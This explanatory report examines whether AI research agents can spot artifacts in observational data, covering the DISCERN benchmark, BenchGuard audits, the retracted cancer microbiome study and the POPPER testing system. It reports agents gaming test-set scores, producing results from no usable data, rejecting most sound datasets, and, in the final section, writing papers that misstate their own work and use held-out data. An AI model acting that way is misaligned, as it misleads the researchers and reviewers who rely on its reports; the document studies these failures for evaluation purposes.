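Fa and Culjak argue that agents' strong success at programming will not carry over to observational research. An agent can test a program within seconds, and each failure rules something out, so repeated attempts move towards a program that works. When an agent analyses a fixed dataset, another attempt usually just adds another plausible explanation. In their view, only experiments can reliably narrow the possibilities.

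Good evidence supports the contrast. The neural networks that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia passed the standard test on new patients, and the genome software described earlier cut up its long stretches without an error message. Ding and colleagues similarly find claims easier to trust where an automatic checker is part of the search, as in mathematics, where proof software accepts or rejects every step. Of the nine systems they identified that run the whole research cycle by themselves, only one had outside validation within the cycle, and it predates language models.

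But a quick, automatic check such as a test-set score is not always a safeguard. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested misused these scores by choosing whatever scored best. *An End-User Audit* describes a slower version of this process, in which researchers adapt their models to a public test set without meaning to cheat. In some cases the reported accuracy exceeds the repeatability of the laboratory measurements, which suggests that the models have fitted errors in the data.

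Fa and Culjak also underestimate what analysis can rule out. Schmidt showed without an experiment that Syuzhet's filter bent a straight line into a wave. Zech and colleagues exposed their network's reliance on hospitals by changing the mix of patients in images they already had. In both cases, the researchers worked out what an artifact would do under altered conditions and then checked. Fa and Culjak's own remedy depends on this kind of analysis, because they want agents to run checks that a claim would fail if it came from confounding, selection or measurement error.

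Testing differs between programming and observational research mainly because a programmer can often write down in advance what a program should do, while in observational research someone first has to think of the artifact and work out which result would reveal it. Nobody can run an experiment on the past, so studies of nineteenth-century newspapers or novels have to rely mostly on such checks and on evidence from other archives.

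## Can AI agents spot artifacts themselves?

AI agents usually notice when something is wrong with a dataset, but they often misidentify the problem, and they also raise alarms about sound data. The most detailed evidence comes from DISCERN, the test tasks that Huang and colleagues released in September 2026. They took public datasets from genetics, cell biology and protein science, damaged some of them in known ways and left others intact. They then gave 203 tasks to eight language models working as agents. The tasks fall into three levels:

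| Level | What the agent does | Tasks | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides whether a dataset is fit to use | 64 with a planted defect, 7 borderline, 8 sound | Finding the right problem and dealing with it, or accepting sound data |
| 2 | Runs an analysis and reports the result | 78 with a trap, 24 without | Correct numbers, recognising the problem, a suitable method, and a conclusion that reflects the limits of the analysis |
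| 3 | Reads a summary of evidence and proposes a hypothesis, or declines to | 14 with surprising evidence, 8 with expected evidence | Faithfulness to the evidence, sound reasoning and novelty |

The sound datasets are controls that show whether a checker raises false alarms. Faulty and sound versions of a task have the same prompt and answer form, so an agent can't tell from the wording whether anything is wrong. At the first two levels, a program compares the agent's work with a reference solution, a language model checks the grade, and a person settles any disagreement. At level 3, other models criticise each hypothesis over three rounds. A language model then grades it, and the researchers review the result.

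### Two of the traps

Stray RNA is one source of artifacts. To measure which genes are active in single cells, a machine seals each cell in a droplet and counts the RNA molecules inside. Some cells burst beforehand, and their RNA drifts into all the droplets. In a blood sample, haemoglobin RNA from broken red cells can end up in droplets with white cells, which do not make haemoglobin.

Stray RNA can make a gene look like a marker, which is a gene whose activity identifies one type of cell. Suppose every droplet picks up 5 stray molecules of haemoglobin RNA. A droplet with a large cell holds 5,000 RNA molecules, and a droplet with a small cell holds 1,000. Analysts compare each gene's share of the total, and haemoglobin's share is 0.1% for the large cells and 0.5% for the small ones. The gene therefore appears five times as active in the small cells, although neither type makes haemoglobin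 RNA.

The gene appears in every group of cells and in droplets without a cell, and both are clues that it is contamination. At level 1, an agent should use the empty droplets to estimate and remove the contamination. At level 2, it should recognise that haemoglobin is not a marker for any of the white cells.

The other trap is the genome software described in the first section, whose default setting breaks long marked stretches into fragments. On the test data, the default setting finds 3.4 million marked DNA letters, while the correct setting finds 6.4 million. An agent that reports the smaller figure without qualification scores zero.

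An agent can recognise an artifact and still replace it with another wrong number. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the correct setting, reported 6.43 million letters and warned about the default, scoring 87 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 also chose the correct setting and named the pitfall, but it reported 28.21 million letters, more than four times the reference figure, and scored 50.

Some agents produced empty results even when the researchers had planted nothing. In one such task, agents had to link genetic variants to a disease through the variants' predicted effect on gene activity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each used more than 18,000 variants, but GPT-4.1 and GLM-5.2 returned a table of results even though their calculations included no usable variants.

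### Hits, misses and false alarms

Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations at level 1, 34.2% at level 2 and 0.6% at level 3. The level 3 figure, one evaluation out of 172, understates how well the agents did. In 78 of the 172, the agent declined to propose a hypothesis, and the scoring rules cap such an answer at 83 points however well the agent justifies it.

The results for level 1 are the most useful for judging an agent as a checker of data. The percentages in the table come from Huang and colleagues, and most of the counts are the whole numbers that fit them:

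| Data | Outcome | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or borderline (568 evaluations) | Hit: right diagnosis and suitable action | 319 | 56.2% |
| | Right diagnosis, no action | 45 | 7.9% |
| | Noticed a problem but gave the wrong cause | 123 | 21.7% |
| | Complete miss | 8 | 1.4% |
| | Other, such as a partial remedy or declining to judge | 73 | 12.9% |
| Sound (64 evaluations) | Accepted | 19 | 29.7% |
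| | False alarm or excessive caution | 45 | 70.3% |

Agents rarely missed a problem completely, but they blamed the wrong cause in more than a fifth of these evaluations. A wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that leaves the fault in place. These errors were concentrated in three areas, including single-cell RNA, where agents misdiagnosed about half of the detectable defects. In the other five areas, they misdiagnosed 5% to 13%.

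The agents accepted fewer than a third of the sound datasets. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight, but GPT-6 Astra accepted only one, even though it had the highest overall score in DISCERN and the highest average score on the faulty and borderline datasets. A high detection score therefore does not by itself show that an agent can tell bad data from good.

The 45 failed evaluations earned a little under a third of the available credit on average, so some of the false alarms were milder faults than a flat rejection. Some also depend on what one counts as an artifact rather than a normal feature of the data. In the protein control, for example, X-ray methods usually don't show hydrogen atoms, so an agent should treat their absence as normal and add them as routine preparation.

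False alarms would outnumber real warnings, as with the AI auditor in the previous section. If one dataset in ten had a serious fault, agents with the error rates in the table would flag about 73 of every 100 datasets, about 10 of them faulty and 63 sound. About one warning in seven would concern a faulty dataset, little better than the one in ten expected from picking datasets at random. Warnings about a specific fault are more useful because a person can check them, but someone would still have to check all 73.

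An agent that acts on a false alarm can also create an artifact. In one borderline task, a blood sample from a patient with severe COVID-19 looks very different from the others. The disease causes the difference, so an agent that discards the sample as faulty removes part of the effect being studied. In a level 2 task, one batch of blood contains far fewer B cells (a type of immune cell) than another. The agent should treat this difference as real, but software that evens out technical differences between batches can erase it.

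At level 1, eight tasks required the agent either to recognise that the evidence was insufficient or to refrain from claiming a defect. The agent claimed a defect in 24 of the 64 evaluations of these tasks.

### Does the conclusion reflect the problem?

A warning in an agent's notes is of little use if the agent ignores it in its conclusion, so Level 2 has separate scores for recognising a problem and for reflecting it in the reported result. The agent got full credit for recognising the problem in 425 of the 624 evaluations with a trap. In 126 of those 425 (30%), it got only half credit for reflecting the problem in the result.

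The share was 21% for traps in the software or procedure, 34% for confounds in the data and 47% for statistical traps. Part of the difference may arise because an agent can often get around a software trap by changing a setting, whereas a confound may leave a doubt that the agent has to account for in its conclusion.

In some tasks, the graders based half credit on how the agent handled the analysis rather than on how it worded its report. The half-credit figure is therefore better evidence of incomplete follow-through than of overconfident conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, lost half the credit in the genome task even though it had chosen the right setting and named the trap.

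### Surprising evidence

An artifact and a discovery can look alike because both may contradict what scientists expect. At level 3, Huang and colleagues prompted each model for a prediction, then showed it the evidence. They counted a surprising case only if the evidence contradicted the model's prediction.

In one case, the researchers shifted the human measurements so that a stretch of DNA that helps control genes seems much more active in humans than in other primates. The agent should compare the stretch with the rest of the human data, notice that everything has shifted, and reject the apparent discovery.

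In most other surprising cases, the agent is supposed to accept the evidence. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis consistent with it in 92% of the surprising cases, while GPT-6 Astra declined to propose anything in all of them. Neither result is good evidence of judgement, because an agent could produce the first by always believing the data, or the second by never believing it, without telling the cases apart.

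The scoring of these cases is also open to question. Eight of the 14 surprising cases use results that the researchers altered. In one, they reversed the direction of a link between a gene and the severity of cystic fibrosis, because the method behind such links often gets the direction wrong. An agent should accept the reversed link provisionally and ask for further tests. But a careful scientist might reasonably refuse to build a hypothesis on it, and here would have been right to do so.

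### Would it help to tell an agent to look for artifacts?

DISCERN doesn't test this directly, because Huang and colleagues used one prompt for all the tasks in a group. The agents also had some encouragement to be careful, since Level 1 consists of checking data and the genome task's prompt included an instruction for agents to verify their output before trusting it.

The level 1 results suggest that a general warning would do little for an agent that is already checking data. Agents completely missed only 1.4% of the problems, so extra suspicion could hardly help them notice more, but it could easily make them reject more sound data. A warning might help more in ordinary research, where an agent trying to answer a question may never check its dataset. Naming the likely fault might also help, since agents often gave the wrong cause, but the person writing the prompt would already have to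 suspect that fault.

A fair experiment would run the same agent with and without the warning, on both faulty and sound data. If the warning raised both hits and false alarms, the agent would have become more likely to flag any data, but no better at telling faulty data from sound data.

### How far the DISCERN results apply

The planted defects are all types that specialists already know, such as contamination, duplicated records and wrong units. DISCERN therefore can't measure how an agent would handle an artifact that nobody has thought of. Each level also starts from freshly prepared material, so the scores don't show how errors build up over a whole project. The agents may have recognised some of the datasets from their training.

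The benchmark compares models with one another, not with human scientists. People might also reject some of the clean controls, particularly if they expected a trick. Level 1 had only eight clean controls, one for each area of research, so a few unusual ones could have greatly affected the 29.7%. The averages also include GPT-4.1, an old model that scored 40 overall, while the other seven scored between 62 and 78. Models newer than those tested are now available and may do better.

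Performance also depends on the field. Huang and colleagues added 30 physics tasks, on which the average score for checking data was 71, close to the 74 in the life sciences, but the average for analysis was 56, compared with 68. Digitised books and newspapers differ from the life sciences even more than physics does, and they rarely come with a built-in check like the empty droplets.

### Can AI check other people's work?

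In DISCERN, agents check data they are about to use. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for faults in the tests used to score scientific agents. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a model the task instructions, the reference solution, the scoring program and details of the computing environment. The model has to find errors and contradictions among them.

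They tried BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks. Human experts had independently revised 17 of these, and the team split the revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models then audited the tasks:

| Whose findings count | Issues matched exactly, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 |
| At least three of the five models | 11 |
| At least two of the five models | 15 |
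| Any of the five models | 20 |

Pooling everything the models reported raised the number of matches from 13 to 20, because different models found different issues. Keeping only the issues that a majority of models reported left fewer reports to read, but it caught fewer issues than the best model alone. A majority can also be wrong, because language models share some of their errors.

The pooled reports contained 383 findings, and 272 of them did not match any expert revision, even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand in under an hour. Most were harmless complaints about scoring, objections to defensible method choices, or requests for minor clarification. Only 24 described a serious contradiction. Many of those were duplicates, leaving five distinct problems, which nobody outside the team has confirmed.

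In one of the five cases, a reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged the omission, but the expert reviewers had not marked it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's writer knew why the samples were dropped and so did not notice that readers wouldn't know.

The count of 20 also depends on the language model that decided which matches were exact. Two other models judged the same pairs and counted 19 and 17. More importantly, 21 of the 24 issues were unclear or incomplete instructions, so BenchGuard's results are mainly evidence that models can compare documents and find gaps. An artifact such as uneven text recognition can exist without any contradiction between an analysis plan and its code.

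In an audit of a second benchmark, BenchGuard helped to find 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One was contaminated test data, which only Claude Opus 4.6 caught. For each task in this audit, the models also received a program that an agent had written. Adding these programs raised the number of exact matches for four of the five models. On the bioinformatics tasks, where the models received only summaries of agents' work, the number rose for two models and fell for two.

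### Leakage visible in a published paper

Data leakage was easier to find in a 2021 paper on a drone that recognises rescue gestures. The developers recorded six people performing ten gestures and put 90% of the samples into a training set and 10% into a test set, on which the program scored 99.09%. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave the paper to six language models from different companies, with no critique attached. All six concluded that the test was probably not independent.

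Their reasoning was sound. A random split would put the same people, and almost identical frames from the same video, in both the training and test sets. The program could then do well by recognising how a particular person stands or moves. A proper test would keep all of a test person's samples out of training. The paper did not describe such a split, and 10% is an unlikely share for one, since one person out of six would contribute about 17% of the samples if everyone contributed equally. The models also flagged that the training and test scores rose almost in step and that the program rarely confused similar gestures.

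This is strong circumstantial evidence, but only a test on new people would show how much the leakage inflated the score. The models' details were less reliable than their verdict. Three models gave different totals for the number of samples, and only DeepSeek-V3's figure of 9,869 matched the sum of the counts for the ten gestures. Only GLM-5's answer mentioned that the makers had kept the version of the program with the highest test score, which is a separate form of leakage.

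The six correct verdicts seem to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that their AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the finished papers. What the papers disclosed probably explains the difference. The gesture paper gave the number of people and the size of the split, so a reader could infer the problem.

Varga also made the task easier by asking the models whether the procedure was free from data leakage and by directing them to the relevant graphs. Varga gave all the models the same flawed paper and no sound one for comparison, so a model that found leakage in every paper would also have passed. The agents in DISCERN did find fault with most of the sound data they received.

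## Which tests can rule out an artifact?

A test can help to rule out an artifact only if the artifact and a real effect would probably give different results. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

strength of evidence = chance of this result if the effect is real / chance of this result if it is an artifact

If a test result is 95% likely whether the effect is real or an artifact, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind. If the result is 90% likely when the effect is real and 10% likely when it is an artifact, the ratio is 9, and the odds that the effect is real become nine times higher. Estimating the probability under an artifact requires naming the artifact first, so a test is evidence against particular artifacts and may not be evidence against others.

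In an invented example, an AI research agent searches a digitised archive and reports that British newspapers grew more anxious after 1870. A language model labelled 8% of articles from the 1850s and 1860s as anxious, and 10% of those from the 1870s and 1880s. With 100,000 articles from each period, the difference is about 16 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But the later scans may be clearer, the mix of newspapers may have changed, or the model may detect anxiety more reliably in later English. The agent may also have tried several turning points before settling on 1870.

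### Negative controls

A negative control repeats the analysis where no real effect can exist. The agent could shuffle the dates among the articles 1,000 times and rerun the whole analysis each time, including its search for a turning point. If the shuffled archives often show a rise of two points, the claim fails, because the method can produce such a rise when there is no real change over time.

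Passing this test is weak evidence against most artifacts. Shuffling breaks both the link between date and scan quality and any link between date and anxiety, so a false rise caused by clearer scans would disappear too. A better test is a restricted shuffle, in which the agent exchanges labels only between articles from the same newspaper with equally clear scans. Clear scans are still more common in the later period, so a rise that depends on them remains after the shuffle. If the shuffled data still go from 8% to 10%, scan quality and the choice of newspapers are enough to explain the finding. The test needs clear and poor scans from both periods, because otherwise a real rise would also remain after the shuffle.

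Studies that count words can use placebo words as a control. If "dread" and "peril" became 25% more common, the agent can check words unrelated to anxiety, such as "Tuesday" and "wooden". If those words rose by a similar amount, the increase would not be evidence of growing anxiety. The placebos should be as easy for OCR to misread as the anxious words, and as concentrated in particular kinds of article. The random phrases in the Google Books dispute did not meet the second condition.

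An even better control is an outcome that history could not have affected. Newspapers sometimes reprinted psalms, whose wording did not change in 1870. If the model labels a larger share of a psalm's later printings as anxious, the cause must be in the scanning or labelling. Finding no increase would make those causes less likely, but it would not rule out a change in the mix of newspapers.

### Comparing like with like

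To check the mix, the agent can sort the articles into groups, or strata, such as London dailies and provincial weeklies, and measure the change within each. A change of zero within each group would sink the claim, because a shift in the archive's mix would then explain the whole rise. Reweighting gives the same answer by fixing each group's share:

adjusted change = sum over groups of (fixed share × change within the group)

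The agent can adjust only for what somebody recorded, and a group such as "provincial weeklies" may be so broad that it hides a shift from farming towns to mining towns. Adjustment can also remove a real effect. If editors responded to public fear by adding a column about disasters, a comparison within each type of column would miss the change.

### Planting a known signal

A researcher can plant a signal of known size to test whether the method is equally sensitive in both periods. For the newspapers, the researcher could print 1,000 passages that readers agree are anxious, add the blur and stains typical of each period to the images, and run them through the same software. If the model recognises 60% of the passages in the early style and 75% in the later style, a constant true rate of 13.3% would produce the observed 8% and 10%, so the difference would no longer be evidence for the claim.

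Equal recognition rates across periods would be only partly reassuring, because planted passages may be more obvious than real ones. The researcher should plant calm passages too, because a method that finds every anxious passage can still mislabel more calm passages as anxious in one period than in another.

### Running every defensible analysis

Agents make it practical to run every reasonable version of an analysis. Four definitions of anxiety, three minimum scan qualities, three ways of weighting the newspapers and two starting years make 72 versions. A rise that appears in only a few of them probably depends on a convenient choice, as the results did when two agents analysed the same vitamin D survey. A rise that disappears whenever the agent leaves out poor scans is more informative, because it suggests that those scans produced the rise.

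All 72 versions use the same archive, so their results are not 72 separate pieces of evidence. Someone also has to choose which versions are defensible, and an agent biased toward a particular answer can fill the list with versions that support it.

### Holding data back

A researcher can withhold half of the newspapers from the agent before it starts. The agent explores the other half, finalizes its hypothesis and code, and then runs the code once on the withheld half. If the rise is missing there, the agent probably found a fluke by searching.

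Random halves of a dataset share the same scanners, labelling model and selection history, so an artifact usually appears in both, just as a real trend would. Splitting the data by the suspected source of the artifact is a stricter test. If one company scanned some of the newspapers from microfilm and another scanned the rest from paper, the researcher could hold out everything the second company scanned and check whether the trend appears there.

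### A different source or a new experiment

All these checks reuse the original archive, but a separate source can rule out several possible causes of an artifact at once. Researchers could draw newspapers at random from the Victorian press directories, find surviving paper copies, and have people judge the articles with the dates hidden. About 3,200 independent articles from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 10%. Finding no rise would cast serious doubt on the agent's claim. If the readers did find a rise, the scans, the model and the archive's selection could not explain it. Uneven survival of the paper copies still could, as could bias if readers guessed the period from the writing style.

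An experiment is a stronger test because the researcher changes the supposed cause and keeps everything else the same. Researchers can't experiment on the mood of Victorian newspapers, but they can experiment on how it is measured, for instance by scanning the same pages at two levels of quality.

Experiments can contain artifacts too. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified what it made.

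### The cancer microbiome

In March 2020, *Nature* published a finding that many of these tests could have challenged. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported that most major types of cancer had their own signature of microbes in both blood and tumours. They had searched 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data. Most of their machine-learning classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that the paper had been cited 610 times and was key to the founding of the biotech company Micronoma.

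Sequencing machines read DNA and RNA in short pieces called reads. Poore and colleagues took the reads that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome and compared them with 59,974 microbial genomes. They then adjusted the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres, a step called normalisation, and trained the classifiers on the result.

The first clue was that some of the microbes were implausible predictors of cancer. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) pointed out in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that the best predictor of adrenal cancer was a virus that infects crustaceans. For prostate cancer, it was a microbe from hydrothermal vents on the sea floor. They also noted that after the strictest filtering, only five of the 33 classifiers significantly beat a rule that ignored the microbes. That rule is hard to beat for rare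 cancers. Adrenal cancer made up 0.4% of the samples, so always predicting "no" is right more than 99% of the time.

The odd predictor gave the critics a reason to return to the original reads, although such a predictor does not prove an error. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed 1,255 samples from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer. Using a newer and more complete human genome, it found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample among the supposedly non-human ones.

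Many unfinished microbial genomes in public databases contain stretches of human DNA by mistake. The database that Poore and colleagues had used included such genomes but not the human genome itself, so leftover human reads could match only a microbe. For the three most abundant groups of bacteria in the bladder samples, the average counts per sample were:

| Bacteria | Original study | Re-analysis |
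|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The re-analysis used stricter filtering and a different database, so the table alone can't show which change mattered. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues therefore varied one factor at a time in a single bladder tumour. With a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, the software found 1,434,287 matches, 98.1% of which also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792, whereas most would have remained if they had come from real bacteria.

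They traced the second error to normalisation. None of the 79 adrenal cancer samples contained any reads from the crustacean virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low. A classifier could therefore recognise adrenal cancer from a value unrelated to the virus.

To find out how widespread the problem was, they built a negative control from 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours whose raw counts were all zero. They filled in the normalised values and ran the original code. The typical classifier detected 94% of its target cancers and rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 classifiers, 14 did at least as well as the originals.

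Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed either error, because both arose before training began. The same faulty database had misassigned reads from every patient, and the normalisation had adjusted all the samples as one dataset. An adrenal cancer patient in the test set would therefore have the same telltale number as those in the training set. The same problem hid the hospital artifact in the chest X-rays, but here the researchers' own processing had added some of the clues.

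### Did the normalisation leak the answer?

The mechanism behind those numbers is still in dispute. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that samples of ten cancer types came only from the sequencing centre at the University of North Carolina. Adjusting for the centre could therefore affect some cancers differently from others. In a blog post, *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, gtonkinhill (2023) tested a related mechanism on 200 simulated samples from two imaginary diseases that had no effect on microbes. Normalisation made the samples group by disease when each disease was concentrated in certain batches, but added no visible pattern when each was spread evenly across them.

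However, the simulation gave the software the disease names. Poore and colleagues had given it the sample type, such as tumour or blood, and not the cancer type. The blog's author acknowledged this and concluded that a false cancer signal was possible but not demonstrated.

Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, challenged the inference from the all-zero data. Microbiome researchers often replace each zero with a tiny constant and then compare every count with the rest of the sample:

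value for an absent microbe = log(tiny constant / geometric mean of the sample)

The geometric mean depends on how many kinds of microbe the sample contains. If samples of one cancer contain more kinds, the value for an absent microbe will differ in that cancer, even though the formula never uses the diagnosis. Austin and Korem found such differences for three of the four microbes the critics had highlighted. Steven Salzberg, who co-wrote the re-analysis, accepted the theory in *Reply to Austin and Korem* (Salzberg, 2025) but denied that it contradicted any of the original findings.

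The all-zero test proves that a classifier's success is no evidence that the microbes it relies on are present, but Austin and Korem are right that it does not prove a leak. As they acknowledge, their argument does not make the original conclusion valid. If most of the "microbes" in the rest of a sample are misread human DNA, a summary of the whole sample is not a microbial signature either.

### Checks that seemed to support the study

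The original researchers defended their work in February 2024 with many checks, in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). When they scrambled the cancer labels, the classifiers' performance collapsed. That would happen whether the signal came from real microbes, human DNA or a mark left by a hospital, because scrambling breaks every link with the diagnosis.

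They also trained classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres and found that they performed equally well on raw and normalised data. This is good evidence that the normalisation did not create the whole signal, but not that the signal was microbial, because both versions contained the misassigned reads and one centre handled samples from many hospitals. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, later found that even within a centre, a label for where the tissue was collected predicted cancer type with a median AUC of 0.92, so the strata were too broad to rule out collection site as a source of the signal.

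Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database. But a few contaminated genomes can match many human reads. In the bladder tumour described above, 197,811 reads matched a database of just four genomes of the bacterium *Waddlia*, and nearly all of those reads were human. To test a known signal, Sepich-Poore and colleagues also simulated samples that contained only human reads, and just 0.003% of the reads matched a microbe. That result applies to the study's second method, which used a smaller database, not to the counts that the critics had re-analysed.

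Their best evidence came from repeating the work with cleaner databases and the critics' own software. Cancer types still differed within every centre, so it is harder to dismiss every difference as misread human DNA. Differences between hospitals could still be an alternative explanation.

*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, some findings "are affected and the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

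By then, other studies had used the data. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, which covers 5,734 samples, lists at least a dozen of them and finds that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. One team had used the data to predict patients' survival. Its *Retraction Note* (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin) reports that an updated analysis did not reproduce the results.

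### What the new data showed

Tests on new data from other sources were more conclusive. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer from Genomics England, a national sequencing project in which differences between batches were small. Only colorectal cancer had a microbial signature reliable enough to identify it. The classifier's positive results were correct 95% of the time for colorectal cancer and 45% of the time for oral cancer, and the median for all the cancers was 18%.

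The figures are low partly because some of the cancers are rare. The median AUC was 0.85, so the reads carried some information about most cancers. The new data therefore contradict the claim that nearly every cancer has a distinctive signature, but they don't rule out weaker differences.

A different laboratory method supported the same conclusion. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compares bacteria inferred from The Cancer Genome Atlas with those found in oral tumours by sequencing a bacterial gene. The correlation with the laboratory measurements was 0.73 for one program's results and −0.03 for those of the retracted method.

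Checking for microbes known to be present was less helpful for exposing the error. According to Zhu and colleagues, the retracted method found high levels of human papillomavirus (HPV) in patients whose cancers were known to carry it. A method can detect a real microbe where it is abundant and still report others that are absent. The newer method of Gihawi, Wood and colleagues agreed with the standard HPV test in 47 of 48 cases, but this too is evidence only about HPV.

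Sequencing more tumours is not enough to show that a microbe affects cancer. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* describes many widely reported links as unreliable, but also reports a laboratory test of one bacterium, *Streptococcus anginosus*. In that test, the bacterium made oral cancer cells grow faster and spread. This supports an effect on those cells, but the effect in patients could differ.

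### How POPPER combines tests

An agent that keeps running checks until one is significant will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

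One agent reads the hypothesis and the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data. It proposes a measurable consequence and a null hypothesis that should hold if the main claim is false. A language model discards proposals that do not follow from the claim. A second agent then writes the code and obtains a P value. The system converts the P value to an e-value, multiplies it by the earlier e-values, and continues until the product passes a threshold or the tests run out.

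An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis. Staking all the winnings on each new test multiplies the e-values together, but the bettor still cannot expect to make money if the null hypothesis is true. The product therefore also averages at most 1, and it can reach 20 no more than 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1. This limit holds even if the agent decides when to stop after seeing each result.

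POPPER uses this conversion:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), which for κ = 0.5 gives e = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. Two such tests give a combined e-value of 5 × 5 = 25, which is above the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. Two tests at p = 0.05 give only 5. A test with p = 1 gives 0.5, which halves the product.

In one example, the system tested the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of an immune protein. The first test had a P value of 1, which gave 0.5, and the second had a P value of 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no P value, and the published total implies that it also counted as 0.5. The fourth had a P value of 0.00047, which brought the total to 30.8. The researchers had set the error rate at 10%, and the total exceeded the corresponding threshold of 10, so the system accepted the claim.

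They tested POPPER on 86 published hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which spans six fields, and on two sets of claims about genes and immune proteins. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data. Power is the share of true hypotheses that the system accepted:

| Test set | POPPER, false positives | POPPER, power | False positives without the relevance check | False positives with Fisher's method of combining P values |
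|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% | 17.3% |

The false-positive rates were near or below the 10% target, and the system missed roughly two in five true claims. On the interleukin-2 task, it did about as well as nine specialists and worked almost ten times as fast, although that is too few people for a precise comparison. These results came from Claude Sonnet 3.5. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the false-positive rate rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2. The mathematics holds only if the agent chooses relevant tests and calculates valid P values.

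### Why the error rate does not cover artifacts

Shuffling a column destroys artifacts along with real effects. Error rates measured on shuffled data therefore include false findings caused by chance or the agent's mistakes, but not those caused by artifacts in the original data.

The guarantee also assumes that if the main claim is false, the null hypothesis of every test is true. An artifact can violate this assumption. In the newspaper example, even if newspapers did not grow more anxious, clearer scans could raise the share of articles labelled anxious. The claim would then be false, but so would the null hypothesis of "no change in the archive". The e-value would correctly reject that null hypothesis, and the agent would wrongly accept the claim.

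More tests on the same archive make this worse. If the artifact gives p = 0.01 in each test, the combined e-value rises from 5 after one test to 625 after four. With 100,000 articles per period, the rise from 8% to 10% would give an e-value above 10²⁶ in a single test.

Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER has so far run only on existing datasets, although its design allows for laboratory experiments. Existing data can be enough if they come from a process that the suspected artifact could not have affected. For the newspapers, only a test of that kind, such as the blind reading of paper copies, should count towards the threshold. To reach the threshold of 20 by itself, the test would need a P value of 0.000625 or less. It would take about 7,400 articles from each period to have an 80% chance of getting a P value that low, compared with 3,200 for an ordinary significance test.

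## What do human reviewers need to see, and how much can they check?

Reviewers need data, code and time to run the tests that can rule out an artifact, but they usually receive only a finished paper. The paper's description of the work can read the same whether or not the work took place. For example, a language model can write "we repeated the experiment with ten random seeds" when only nine runs finished. A detailed, consistent paper used to be modest evidence of care because it took weeks to write, but an AI research agent can produce an equally polished one in minutes.

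Reviewers miss most errors even in papers written by people. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. Two such reviewers together would still miss about half the errors, and more if they tended to overlook the same ones.

### How often do agents' papers match their work?

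*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' papers with the files behind them. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. Each agent handed in a paper with its code and logs.

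None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which compared the paper with the recorded work. Many had several faults:

| Fault | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper describes work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
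| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
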